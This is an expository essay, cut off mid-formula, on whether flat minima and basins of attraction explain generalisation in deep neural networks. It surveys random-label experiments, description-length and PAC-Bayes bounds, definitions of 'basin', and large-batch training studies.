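# Flat minima and basins of attraction as explanations of generalisation in deep networks

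## The problem of generalisation and the meanings of "basin"

A deep neural network is a mathematical function, arranged in layers, with very many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers so that the function gives the right output on a collection of examples. Trained networks usually also give the right output on new inputs. Researchers call this generalisation, and they disagree about why it happens.

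One family of explanations is geometric. Each possible setting of a network's parameters is a point in a space, and a great many of these points fit the training examples. On this account, training tends to end in broad regions of such points, where small changes to the parameters barely worsen the fit, and the networks in these regions are the ones that generalise. The idea goes back to the 1990s. Its central term, "basin", has since acquired several meanings, and an argument that holds under one can fail under another.

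### How training works

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images, each showing one of ten kinds of thing (airplanes, cats, trucks and so on). Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and keep the other 10,000 back. Write θ for the full list of a network's n parameters and $f_\theta$ for the function they define. The training loss is the average penalty over the N training examples:

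$$L(\theta)=\frac{\ell_1(\theta)+\ell_2(\theta)+\dots+\ell_N(\theta)}{N}$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the penalty on the i-th example, which is large when the output $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the image $x_i$ is far from the label $y_i$. Plotting L as a height above each point of parameter space gives a surface called the loss landscape, and training is a search for low points on it.

Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. Computing that direction from all 50,000 images at every step is expensive, so in practice researchers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a random batch $B_t$ of b examples:

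$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. A run is one complete training of a network, with its own random starting weights and its own order of examples. The test error is the fraction of held-back images that the network gets wrong, and the generalisation error is the test error minus the training error.

At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero, so the shape of the ground depends on the second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian H is the matrix of all of them. For a small change δ to the parameters at a minimum θ*,

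$$L(\theta^*+\delta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature of the loss along one direction. The loss rises steeply along directions with large eigenvalues and stays nearly level along those with eigenvalues near zero. According to the summary of measurements by Huang and Deng (2026) in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trained networks have a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters raise the loss only a little, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The largest eigenvalue is one of several measures of sharpness.

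### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by limits on the class of functions a method can choose from. If the class is limited, the method is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck, so a good fit on the sample is a reliable sign of good performance on new data. This guarantee looked doubtful for modern networks, which often have far more parameters than training examples.

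Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network can fit random labels as well as true ones. They trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10 twice, first with the true labels and then with random labels that had no relation to the images. They kept the rest of the set-up the same. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On the test images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any tuning for the task.

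The same network, trained by the same procedure to the same perfect training score, can generalise well or not at all, so the training score cannot explain the difference.

There are two obvious ways to rescue the classical account. Perhaps SGD reaches only a small part of what the network could in principle express, and that effective class is simple enough for the guarantee to apply. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, spell out why this fails. If the effective class were simple, a network trained on random labels would have shown a high training error, because a simple class cannot match arbitrary noise. It showed almost none. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a standard measure of a class's flexibility, its Rademacher complexity:

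$$R=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{h}\ \frac{s_1h(x_1)+s_2h(x_2)+\dots+s_Nh(x_N)}{N}\Big]$$

Each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random, so the formula measures how well the best function h in the class can match random signs. If the class can match any sequence of signs, the value is about 1, its maximum, and the guarantee based on it is vacuous.

The other proposed explanation is that generalisation comes from regularisers, which practitioners add to training to discourage over-complicated fits. The 85.75% above was achieved without them. Adding random cropping of the images and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards small values, raised it to 89.05%, a useful gain, but most of the performance was there without them.

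Random labels change the loss landscape, but networks can also fit correctly labelled training data and generalise badly. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) constructed such networks in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained a network on photographs of house numbers from the same starting weights as an ordinary run, but added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both networks fitted the training set perfectly, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on the test set and the other 28.2%. On a toy problem with two classes, they searched for bad minima in the same way from points all along the path of an ordinary run that ended at 98.5% test accuracy, and found them close to every point.

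An interpolating network is one that makes no errors on its training examples. Interpolating networks that generalise poorly exist in the same loss landscape as those that generalise well, and they lie near the path that training takes. The problem is to explain why training ends at the networks that generalise well.

### Three claims in the geometric answer

The geometric answer is a bundle of three claims, and they need separate evidence:

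1. Training favours broad regions of parameter space.
2. Networks in broad regions generalise.
3. Separate runs therefore end up alike.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, state the first two as distinct assumptions. They call the claim about training the volume hypothesis and the claim about generalisation the flat minima hypothesis. (Other authors use "volume hypothesis" for the two together: training finds networks that generalise because those networks fill more of the space that fits the data.)

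The argument that training favours broad regions starts from how volume grows with dimension. If two regions have the same shape but one is twice as wide in every direction, the wider one has four times the area in a plane, eight times the volume in ordinary space, and $2^n$ times the volume in n dimensions. For n = 100, this ratio is about $10^{30}$. For the Inception network above, which has 1,649,402 dimensions, the ratio has nearly half a million digits. Even a region 1% wider in every direction would have more than $10^{7000}$ times the volume. As Huang and colleagues point out, the chance that a random search hits a region depends on its volume, not its width, so modest differences in flatness could become enormous differences in probability.

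This matters, but it leaves a lot open. SGD does not search at random, and the calculation assumes that the wide region is wider in every direction. It also compares one wide region with one narrow region, whereas a landscape might contain $10^{30}$ narrow regions for each wide one, which would cancel the advantage at n = 100. Fan and colleagues make a similar point, that the individual minima training finds need not be large if there are enough of them.

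Whether broad regions generalise is a different kind of question, because it relates the shape of the training loss to performance on data not used in training. Measuring volume cannot settle it, so proponents need a further argument, for instance that the weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits and therefore represent a simpler hypothesis.

The claim that runs end up alike does not follow from the other two, even if both are true. Suppose training is equally likely to end in any of a thousand equally broad regions, and every network in them is 90% accurate on new inputs. Two independent runs would then end in the same region one time in a thousand. Two of these networks could also give different answers on 20% of inputs, if their mistakes fall on entirely different inputs. Runs can also end up alike without broad regions. If the landscape were a single steep bowl, every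 successful run would finish at the same sharp minimum.

To infer from the breadth of these regions that different training runs learn much the same function, one would have to show that there are few broad regions, or that all of them contain much the same function. Reordering the units within a layer changes the weights but not the function, which is at least one reason to expect many regions. It also means that two runs can finish with very different weights and still compute the same function.

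### Three meanings of "basin"

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang say in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) that authors often use "basin" loosely for any area where the loss is fairly low. The word also has at least three meanings that are more precise.

In the study of dynamical systems, a basin of attraction is a set of starting points. If Φ is one step of training, the basin of a minimum θ* is

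$$\beta(\theta^*)=\{\theta_0:\ \Phi^t(\theta_0)\to\theta^*\ \text{as}\ t\to\infty\}$$

and the definition extends to a whole low-loss region as the destination. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term Milnor stable for an isolated minimum whose set of starting points has positive volume. That is the least a minimum needs if random starting weights are to have any chance of leading to it.

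A basin of attraction depends on the training procedure as well as on the landscape. In a one-dimensional valley $L=\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − ηλ), so training converges to the minimum from other points only if λ < 2/η. With curvature λ = 25 and a learning rate of 0.1, the multiplier is −1.5. Each step overshoots by more than the last, and training reaches the minimum only if it starts there. With a learning rate of 0.05, the multiplier in the same valley is −0.25, and training converges from every starting point. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves a similar result for a simple problem with many minima, where those with squared norm above 2/η have basins of attraction of zero volume. Near the edge of the set from which training converges, starting points arbitrarily close together lead to solutions with very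 different norms.

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that these basins can be "riddled", meaning that every starting point in one basin has points from other basins arbitrarily close to it. In one experiment, they trained an image network, VGG-12, on handwritten digits with half the labels corrupted, from a 255 by 255 grid of starting points. They classified the outcomes by which units of the last hidden layer had shrunk to nothing, and counted 1,772 different outcomes. Changing the starting weights by the smallest amount that the computer could represent changed the outcome about 48% of the time. They work out the mathematical route to riddling only for a model with four parameters. For full-size networks, they report signs consistent with riddling across about 500,000 trained networks. Smaller learning rates made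 outcomes reproducible again but somewhat reduced training performance. If they are right, a basin of attraction can have a large total volume without containing any ball, however small.

In the second usage, a basin is a region around a minimum in which the loss stays below a chosen threshold, regardless of where training starts. Huang and colleagues use this definition to measure volumes, with a cutoff of 0.1, because they can compute the volume efficiently. But they argue that a random search is more likely to land in the "attraction basin" of a good minimum. The volume of the basin of attraction determines the chance of ending at a minimum, while the volume below the threshold describes how flat the loss is around it. Their argument therefore holds only if the two volumes grow together, and measuring the volume below the threshold doesn't show that they do.

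Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reserve "basin" for everything that flows towards a low-loss region and call the threshold set a neighbourhood. They also note that the definition in Huang and colleagues uses the word "neighbourhood" without specifying it. The method actually measures a star domain, the set of points reachable from the minimum along a straight line without crossing the threshold.

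Without a limit such as the restriction to straight lines from the minimum, the threshold set can be enormous. Huang and Deng cite a proof that, for sufficiently large networks of a common type, all points with loss below any given threshold form one connected region. Under the threshold definition alone, all good solutions of such a network therefore lie in a single basin, so it makes no sense to ask which basin a training run reached.

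For that reason Neyshabur and colleagues adopt a third meaning, in which a basin is a convex set: a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They require the loss to be nearly constant within the set and higher just outside. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, drop the requirement of a level floor. In their version the loss at any weighted average of points in the basin may exceed the same weighted average of their losses by at most a small ε. The usual test takes two trained networks and computes the loss barrier between them:

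$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big]$$

A barrier of about zero is called linear mode connectivity.

The three meanings of "basin" differ for a horseshoe-shaped valley with a level floor and a hill between its arms. The valley is one basin under the threshold definition. Its two tips lie in different basins under the straight-line definition, since the line between them crosses the hill. There is one basin of attraction if the destination is the whole valley, but a separate one for every point of the floor if the destination is a single point.

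### What it means for two runs to be alike

"Alike" is as slippery as "basin". Two runs can match in any of these respects:

- their weights, by the distance between the two lists of parameters;
- their basin, usually by the loss barrier between them;
- their accuracy on ordinary test data;
- their individual predictions, by functional agreement, the share of inputs on which both give the same answer;
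- their internal representations, meaning the patterns of activity that inputs produce in the hidden layers;
- their behaviour on unusual inputs, unlike those in the training data.

Two networks with identical weights also match in every other sense on the list, but few of the other matches guarantee anything further. Neyshabur and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained on photographs. Two runs from the same pretrained network finished 193 apart, with no barrier between them. Two runs from random weights finished 815 apart with a clear barrier, and a barrier appeared even when both runs started from the same random weights. On chest X-rays, the pairs from random weights also had far less similar internal features than the pairs from pretrained weights, although both networks were accurate.

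Two trained networks can make mostly the same predictions even when they differ considerably in other ways. In Ly and Gong's experiment, pairs of runs from almost identical starting weights often ended in different places, yet they disagreed on only about 2.9% of inputs. Moving the starting points even closer together did not reduce that figure further.

Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary test data can also differ in what they have learned. Juneja and colleagues studied copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that had been trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the final layer. They performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but on sentence pairs designed to catch a model that only looks for shared words, some did well and others failed badly. A model's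 basin predicted its performance on these pairs much better than its sharpness did, as the two groups lay largely in separate straight-line basins with barriers between them.

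## 1993 to 2017: why a flat minimum might generalise

The oldest argument that flat minima generalise comes from coding theory and rests on the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that minimises the combined length of the model's description and the corrections needed to recover the data from it. A model that memorises noise needs few corrections but a long description.

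Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), applied the minimum description length principle to neural networks. They imagined a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights of a trained network and, for each training example, the difference between the network's output and the correct one. The receiver can use these to reconstruct every correct output exactly.

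Weights are real numbers, so the sender has to round them. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each between −1 and 1. Rounding to steps of 1/128 leaves 256 possible values, so each weight takes 8 bits and the whole network takes 8,000. Rounding to steps of 1/8 leaves 16 values, so each weight takes 4 bits and the whole network takes 4,000. At a sharp minimum, the coarser rounding would ruin the fit, and the sender would have to send extra bits to correct the errors. At a flat minimum, the rounded network fits about as well as the original, so the sender saves 4,000 bits.

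The saving can also be measured by volume, since each doubling of a cell's volume saves one bit. A coarse step is 16 times as wide as a fine one, so in 1,000 dimensions the coarse cell has $16^{1000}=2^{4000}$ times the volume, which saves 4,000 bits.

### Why a short description should help

There is a counting argument for why short descriptions go with good generalisation. Suppose that the code is fixed before anyone sees the data, and that a network with a k-bit description fits all N training examples. If a network's true error rate is above r, the chance that it gets all N examples right is at most $(1-r)^N$, which is less than $e^{-rN}$. There are at most $2^k$ networks with k-bit descriptions, so the chance that any bad one among them fits by luck is at most $2^k e^{-rN}$. Setting this equal to a small probability p and solving for r gives, with probability at least 1 − p,

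$$\text{error}\ \le\ \frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/p)}{N}$$

*Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) traces a slightly more general form of this bound to David McAllester in 1998. With 50,000 examples and p = 0.05, the 4,000-bit network has an error of at most 5.6%, and the 8,000-bit network at most 11.1%.

The same calculation gives no useful bound for a modern network. The small Inception network that fitted random labels has 1,649,402 weights. At 4 bits each, the formula gives a bound of about 91, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. A bound below 1 would require a description shorter than about 72,000 bits, or 0.04 bits per weight, which rounding each weight separately won't achieve.

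Hinton and van Camp had a code that could. They thought that giving every weight the same precision was "a terrible waste of bits", since some weights hardly affect the output. So they replaced each weight by a Gaussian distribution Q with its own mean and spread, and had sender and receiver agree in advance on another Gaussian, P. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from Q and transmits it in a code based on P, which is expensive. But once the receiver has recovered the right outputs, he can rerun the same learning algorithm, find Q for himself, and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have reached him as well, so the sender can deduct them from the bill. The net cost of the weight is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q:

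$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right]$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a weight's value doesn't matter, Q can equal P and the weight adds nothing to the description length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit this "bits-back" method to Wallace in 1990. Scherlis and Belrose have since used it to assign description lengths to trained language models.

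Hinton and van Camp tried the method on one problem, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each. They had 105 training examples for a network with 521 weights. They measured the squared error on 420 test molecules as a fraction of the error from always guessing the mean. This fraction was 0.967 with no penalty on the weights, 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay, and 0.286 with the description-length penalty.

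However, an even shorter total description came from a solution in which all the weights except the output bias were equal and negative, and the network did no better than guessing the mean. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing the weights, and they avoided it by introducing the penalty gradually. The counting argument still holds here, because a short description keeps the test error close to the training error without making either small, and this network fits the training data badly too.

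### The search for flat boxes

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, made flatness itself the target of training. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays low and the network function stays almost the same. Finding the whole region is too hard, so they looked for a box inside it, centred on the current weights and with its edges parallel to the axes. If $\Delta_i$ is half the width of the box along weight i, then up to a constant the weights take

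$$B=-(\log\Delta_1+\log\Delta_2+\dots+\log\Delta_n)$$

bits to describe. Their algorithm, flat minimum search, uses gradient descent to minimise the training error plus a multiple of B.

To compute the widths, they imposed two conditions. The first is that no point in the box may change the network's outputs on the training inputs by more than a small tolerance. Many boxes satisfy this, so the second condition picks one by requiring the permitted change in each weight to move the outputs by the same amount. The width for a weight is then inversely proportional to the sensitivity of the outputs to it:

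$$\Delta_i\ \propto\ \Big[\sum_k\Big(\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)^2\Big]^{-1/2}$$

where $o_k$ is the k-th output. They show that, among boxes of equal volume, this choice minimises the average disturbance to the outputs. The gradient of B involves second derivatives, but one step costs the same order of computation as an ordinary training step.

Their cleanest test was a toy classification problem with 200 noisy training points, where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained the ordinary way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten with the same starting weights, trained by flat minimum search, ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The search had effectively removed all but one of the 20 hidden units. In a second test, on small recurrent networks (which process a sequence of inputs), it again switched off a unit that the task didn't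 need.

In the other three tests, the networks predicted the German stock index, the DAX. The score was the sum of the changes whose direction the network predicted correctly, minus the sum of those it got wrong, as a percentage of all changes. Flat minimum search had the best average score in all three tests, but on quarterly data it beat weight decay by only 43.62 to 43.49 over seven trials, with 24 training examples. On weekly data the gap was much wider, 21.26 to 12.97. I would not read much into stock predictions of this size. None of the networks had more than 20 hidden units, so the experiments showed that the idea could work, but not whether it had anything to do with the success of large networks.

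Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also conceded that the method's success depends on which target functions occur in practice. If every possible target function were equally likely, no algorithm could be expected to generalise better than one that only reduces the training error. They assumed that real problems tend to have simple solutions.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory turns the coding argument into a theorem about error rates. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It needs two probability distributions over the weights. The prior P must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. The posterior Q can be any distribution chosen afterwards, and despite the name it need not come from Bayes' rule. The theorem covers a randomised network, which draws a fresh set of weights from Q for each prediction. Write $\hat e(Q)$ for its average error on the N training examples and e(Q)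 for its true error. One form of the bound is that, with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the training set,

$$e(Q)\ \le\ \hat e(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(N/p)}{2(N-1)}}$$

for every Q at once. The divergence is the same quantity as the net cost of the weights in Hinton and van Camp's code, and it takes the place of the k bits in the counting argument.

For a single weight, let P be a Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation σ, and let Q be a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

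$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\ln\frac{\sigma}{s}+\frac{s^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose that σ = 1 and that training has moved the weight 0.5 away from the prior mean. Widening Q then has this effect:

| Spread s of the posterior | Divergence in nats | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.23 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.93 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.2 |

While s is small, each doubling of s saves about one bit, as it did with rounding. The saving stops at s = σ, where the only bits left are those needed because the mean has moved.

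If widening were free, one would always choose s = σ. The price is that noisier weights usually make more errors on the training set, which raises $\hat e(Q)$. Near a minimum, independent noise of spread $s_i$ on each weight raises the training loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,(s_1^2H_{11}+s_2^2H_{22}+\dots+s_n^2H_{nn})$$

on average, where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature along weight i. With the same spread s on every weight this is $\tfrac12 s^2$ times the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues. So the measure of flatness that matters here is closer to the trace than to the largest eigenvalue. A few steep directions do little harm if the other million are level. Huang and Deng give the same explanation in words: at a flat minimum the posterior can stay wide while its expected loss stays low, and this tightens the bound.

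### The first useful numbers

For large networks, these bounds had stayed above 1 until Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, chose Q through a separate training step. To their knowledge, theirs were the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more parameters than training examples.

They used the MNIST handwritten digits, grouped into two classes (0 to 4 and 5 to 9), with 55,000 training images. They trained fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers and between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, using ordinary SGD. Then they put a Gaussian with its own spread around each trained weight and ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the means and spreads together. The objective was a smooth version of the bound, so this stage widened the Gaussians wherever doing so did not raise the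 training error too much.

Across six networks, the bounds on the true error were between 16.1% and 22.3%, while the randomised networks' test error was between 3.2% and 3.5%. The bounds were thus five or six times the test error, but the best general bounds based on network size were useless because they exceeded 100% by orders of magnitude.

In the network with the 16.1% bound, the divergence was 5,144 nats for 471,000 parameters, or about 0.016 bits per parameter. Dziugaite and Roy obtained this bound with a tighter form of the theorem. The square-root version above would have given about 24% for the same network.

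With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound to 1.352, which is vacuous. The PAC-Bayes bound distinguishes true labels from random ones because it depends on the region around the particular solution that training found. This is an advance on the classical guarantees, which could not distinguish the two cases.

A prior centred on zero is spread over all the equivalent arrangements of the hidden units, while Q is concentrated around just one. Dziugaite and Roy prove that, with a prior that treats all the arrangements alike, counting them together could reduce the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. For 600 interchangeable units that is about 3,200 nats, a substantial amount, but they saw no practical way to compute the actual saving. Instead they centred the prior on the network's random starting weights, which gave much better bounds than centring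 it on zero. These weights already favour one arrangement, and the theorem permits using them because they don't depend on the data.

Researchers have extended these bounds to far larger models, but *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a held-out test set. For large language models, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that standard PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights are often vacuous, and derives bounds for the choice of prompt instead. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) claims useful bounds for trained networks without modifying them.

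Some newer work has returned to measuring description length in bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies a language model further trained on tasks with checkable answers. It compresses the change in the weights to a small number of parameters, under a prior that gives shorter descriptions more probability. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a form of the PAC-Bayes inequality that earlier compression-based work on language models had not tried, and gets tighter guarantees for models that grade text than other forms give. Compression can shorten a description without relying on flatness, for instance by changing fewer numbers. A good compression bound is therefore evidence for the description-length argument, but not necessarily for flat minima.

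### The picture of a shifted loss

A less formal argument for flat minima is probably better known than either of these. The test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so the test loss surface should look like the training loss surface shifted slightly sideways. Such a shift changes the loss little at a flat minimum but raises it steeply at a sharp one.

If the test loss at θ is $L(\theta-v)$ for some small shift v, then at a training minimum θ* it exceeds the training loss by about

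$$\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv$$

A shift of 0.1 along a direction of curvature 1 gives an excess loss of 0.005. With curvature 100, the excess is 0.5. This comparison assumes that the shift stays the same when the curvature changes, and there is no general reason why it should.

Consider a model with a single weight that predicts θx, where every input x is either a or −a and the labels are $\theta_0x$ plus noise of variance $\tau^2$. Take half the squared error as the loss. The training loss and the expected test loss are both parabolas with curvature $a^2$, so apart from a constant the test loss really is a shifted copy. The training minimum misses $\theta_0$ by a random amount whose mean square is $\tau^2/(Na^2)$. The average cost of the shift is therefore

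$$\tfrac12\,a^2\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{Na^2}=\frac{\tau^2}{2N}$$

and a has dropped out. Making a ten times larger makes the minimum a hundred times sharper, but the data then pin the weight down ten times more precisely, and the two effects cancel. (Changing a amounts to changing the unit in which the weight is measured, and the same trick works on whole networks.)

Flatness can also increase the test loss. Suppose the training and test loss surfaces differ by a constant slope g instead of a constant shift. The minimum then moves by g/λ along a direction of curvature λ, and the test loss at the training minimum is $g^2/(2\lambda)$ above its lowest value. With g = 0.1, this gap is 0.005 for curvature 1 and 0.00005 for curvature 100, so the flatter direction does worse. Which case applies depends on how sampling noise varies with curvature, and this picture leaves that out.

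The picture of the test surface as a shifted copy of the training surface also assumes that the two have roughly the same shape, which is close to assuming that the network generalises. If the labels on both the training and the test images are random, the training surface still has points where the network makes no errors. No network can be expected to beat guessing on the test images, so the test surface has no such points, and no sideways shift turns one surface into the other. The picture may fairly describe small differences between networks that already generalise well, but it can't explain why they generalise in the first place.

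### What the bounds leave open

PAC-Bayes bounds do not need the shift assumption, but they prove less than the flat minima hypothesis claims. One reason is that they cover a network drawn at random from a region, while people use the single network that training produced. In Dziugaite and Roy's smallest one-layer case, the trained network had a test error of 1.8% and the randomised one 3.4%, and the 16.1% bound applies only to the randomised one. It would be odd for a trained network to be much worse than its noisy neighbours, but the theorem doesn't rule it out, and Dziugaite and Roy say that extending the bound to a fixed network may require additional structure.

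The bounds also depend on how far the region is from the prior mean. In the one-weight formula with σ = 1, a wide posterior (s = 1) whose mean is 3 away from the prior mean has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the prior, while a posterior a tenth as wide, centred on the prior mean, has a divergence of 1.8 nats. If the prior is centred on the starting weights, a flat minimum far from them can therefore have a worse bound than a sharper one nearby.

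An upper bound on the error can't show that sharp minima generalise badly. A sharp minimum forces Q to be narrow, which makes the divergence large and the bound loose, but the error can still be very low. Even among Dziugaite and Roy's six successes, the order of the bounds didn't match the order of the errors. The randomised network with three hidden layers had the lowest test error, 3.2%, and the second-highest bound, 20.1%. The errors were too close together for this mismatch to be strong evidence. But the flat minima hypothesis is about which of two networks has the lower error, and comparing their upper bounds doesn't establish that.

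The theorem holds for every Q, however it is chosen, so it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to end in flat regions. Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only when they are surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good ones. Their experiments with true labels were consistent with this, since the SGD solution lay well inside the broad Gaussian they fitted around it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had believed the opposite twenty years earlier. They considered running ordinary training from several random starting points and keeping the flattest result, but rejected the idea because they thought gradient descent "runs away from flat ranges in weight space".

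## 2016 to 2026: how training might reach flat minima

Whether training moves towards flat regions or away from them depends on its settings, above all the batch size and the learning rate. Large batches let many processors share the work of a single step, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them did worse on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, proposed that these networks did worse because large batches lead to sharp minima and small batches to flat ones.

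### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on images and speech, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They trained each network five times with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, and continued each run until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

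To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss. The box lets each weight $\theta_i$ move by at most $0.001(|\theta_i|+1)$, and the score is

$$100\times\frac{\max_{\delta}L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)}{1+L(\theta)}$$

where δ ranges over the box.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, large batch |
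|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

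A score of 205 means that the loss rises by about 2 somewhere in the box. Guessing among ten digits gives a loss of about 2.3, so well-chosen changes to the weights, of at most 0.0015 for a weight of 0.5, can raise the loss nearly to that level. Random changes of that size would do far less damage, because the loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space.

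Sharpness rose and accuracy fell in all six networks, but a larger rise in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. For the deep network on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose 33-fold and accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

To find out when small-batch and large-batch training diverge, Keskar and colleagues also saved a network after each of 100 epochs (passes through the training set) of small-batch training, then continued training from each saved point with large batches. Runs continued from early epochs ended at sharp minima with poor accuracy, while those continued from later epochs ended at flatter minima with good accuracy. They concluded that noise in small-batch gradients pushes the network out of the basins of attraction of sharp minima, and that large batches can complete the training once the network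 has reached a flat region.

Their attempts to improve large-batch training weaken the link between sharpness and accuracy, because one network lost its disadvantage in accuracy while its sharpness stayed high. With randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% accuracy with large batches and 89.82% with small ones. Its large-batch sharpness was still 469, more than 50 times that of the original small-batch network.

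### Closing the gap

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that large-batch training generalises worse because it takes too few steps. With a fixed number of epochs, a batch 32 times as large means 32 times fewer updates. They found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, so a run with few updates stays closer to its start. Keskar and colleagues had already found that their small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the start as their large-batch ones.

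Hoffer and colleagues made three changes to training with batches of 4,096. They raised the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. They also changed batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each unit's activity by its mean and spread within the batch, so that it used groups of 128 examples. Finally, they trained for as many updates as the small-batch run had made. For ResNet-44, an image network, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

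| Training | Accuracy on held-back images |
|---|---|
| Batch of 128 | 92.83% |
| Batch of 4,096 | 86.10% |
| with a higher learning rate | 89.30% |
| and normalisation in groups of 128 | 90.50% |
| and as many updates as the small-batch run | 93.07% |

In all six networks tested on MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets, the full set of changes either beat small-batch training or came within 0.13 points of it. A large batch is therefore not inherently harmful. But the last change requires far more computation, because making the same number of updates with a batch 32 times as large takes 32 times as many epochs.

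Goyal and colleagues (2017) showed that large batches could also save time. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), they trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a warm-up period with smaller steps. Hoffer and colleagues found that this linear rule worked less well on CIFAR-10.

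These results are sometimes taken as a refutation of the noise explanation, but both methods put back noise that large batches remove. The random part of one SGD step has a variance proportional to

$$\frac{\eta^2}{b}$$

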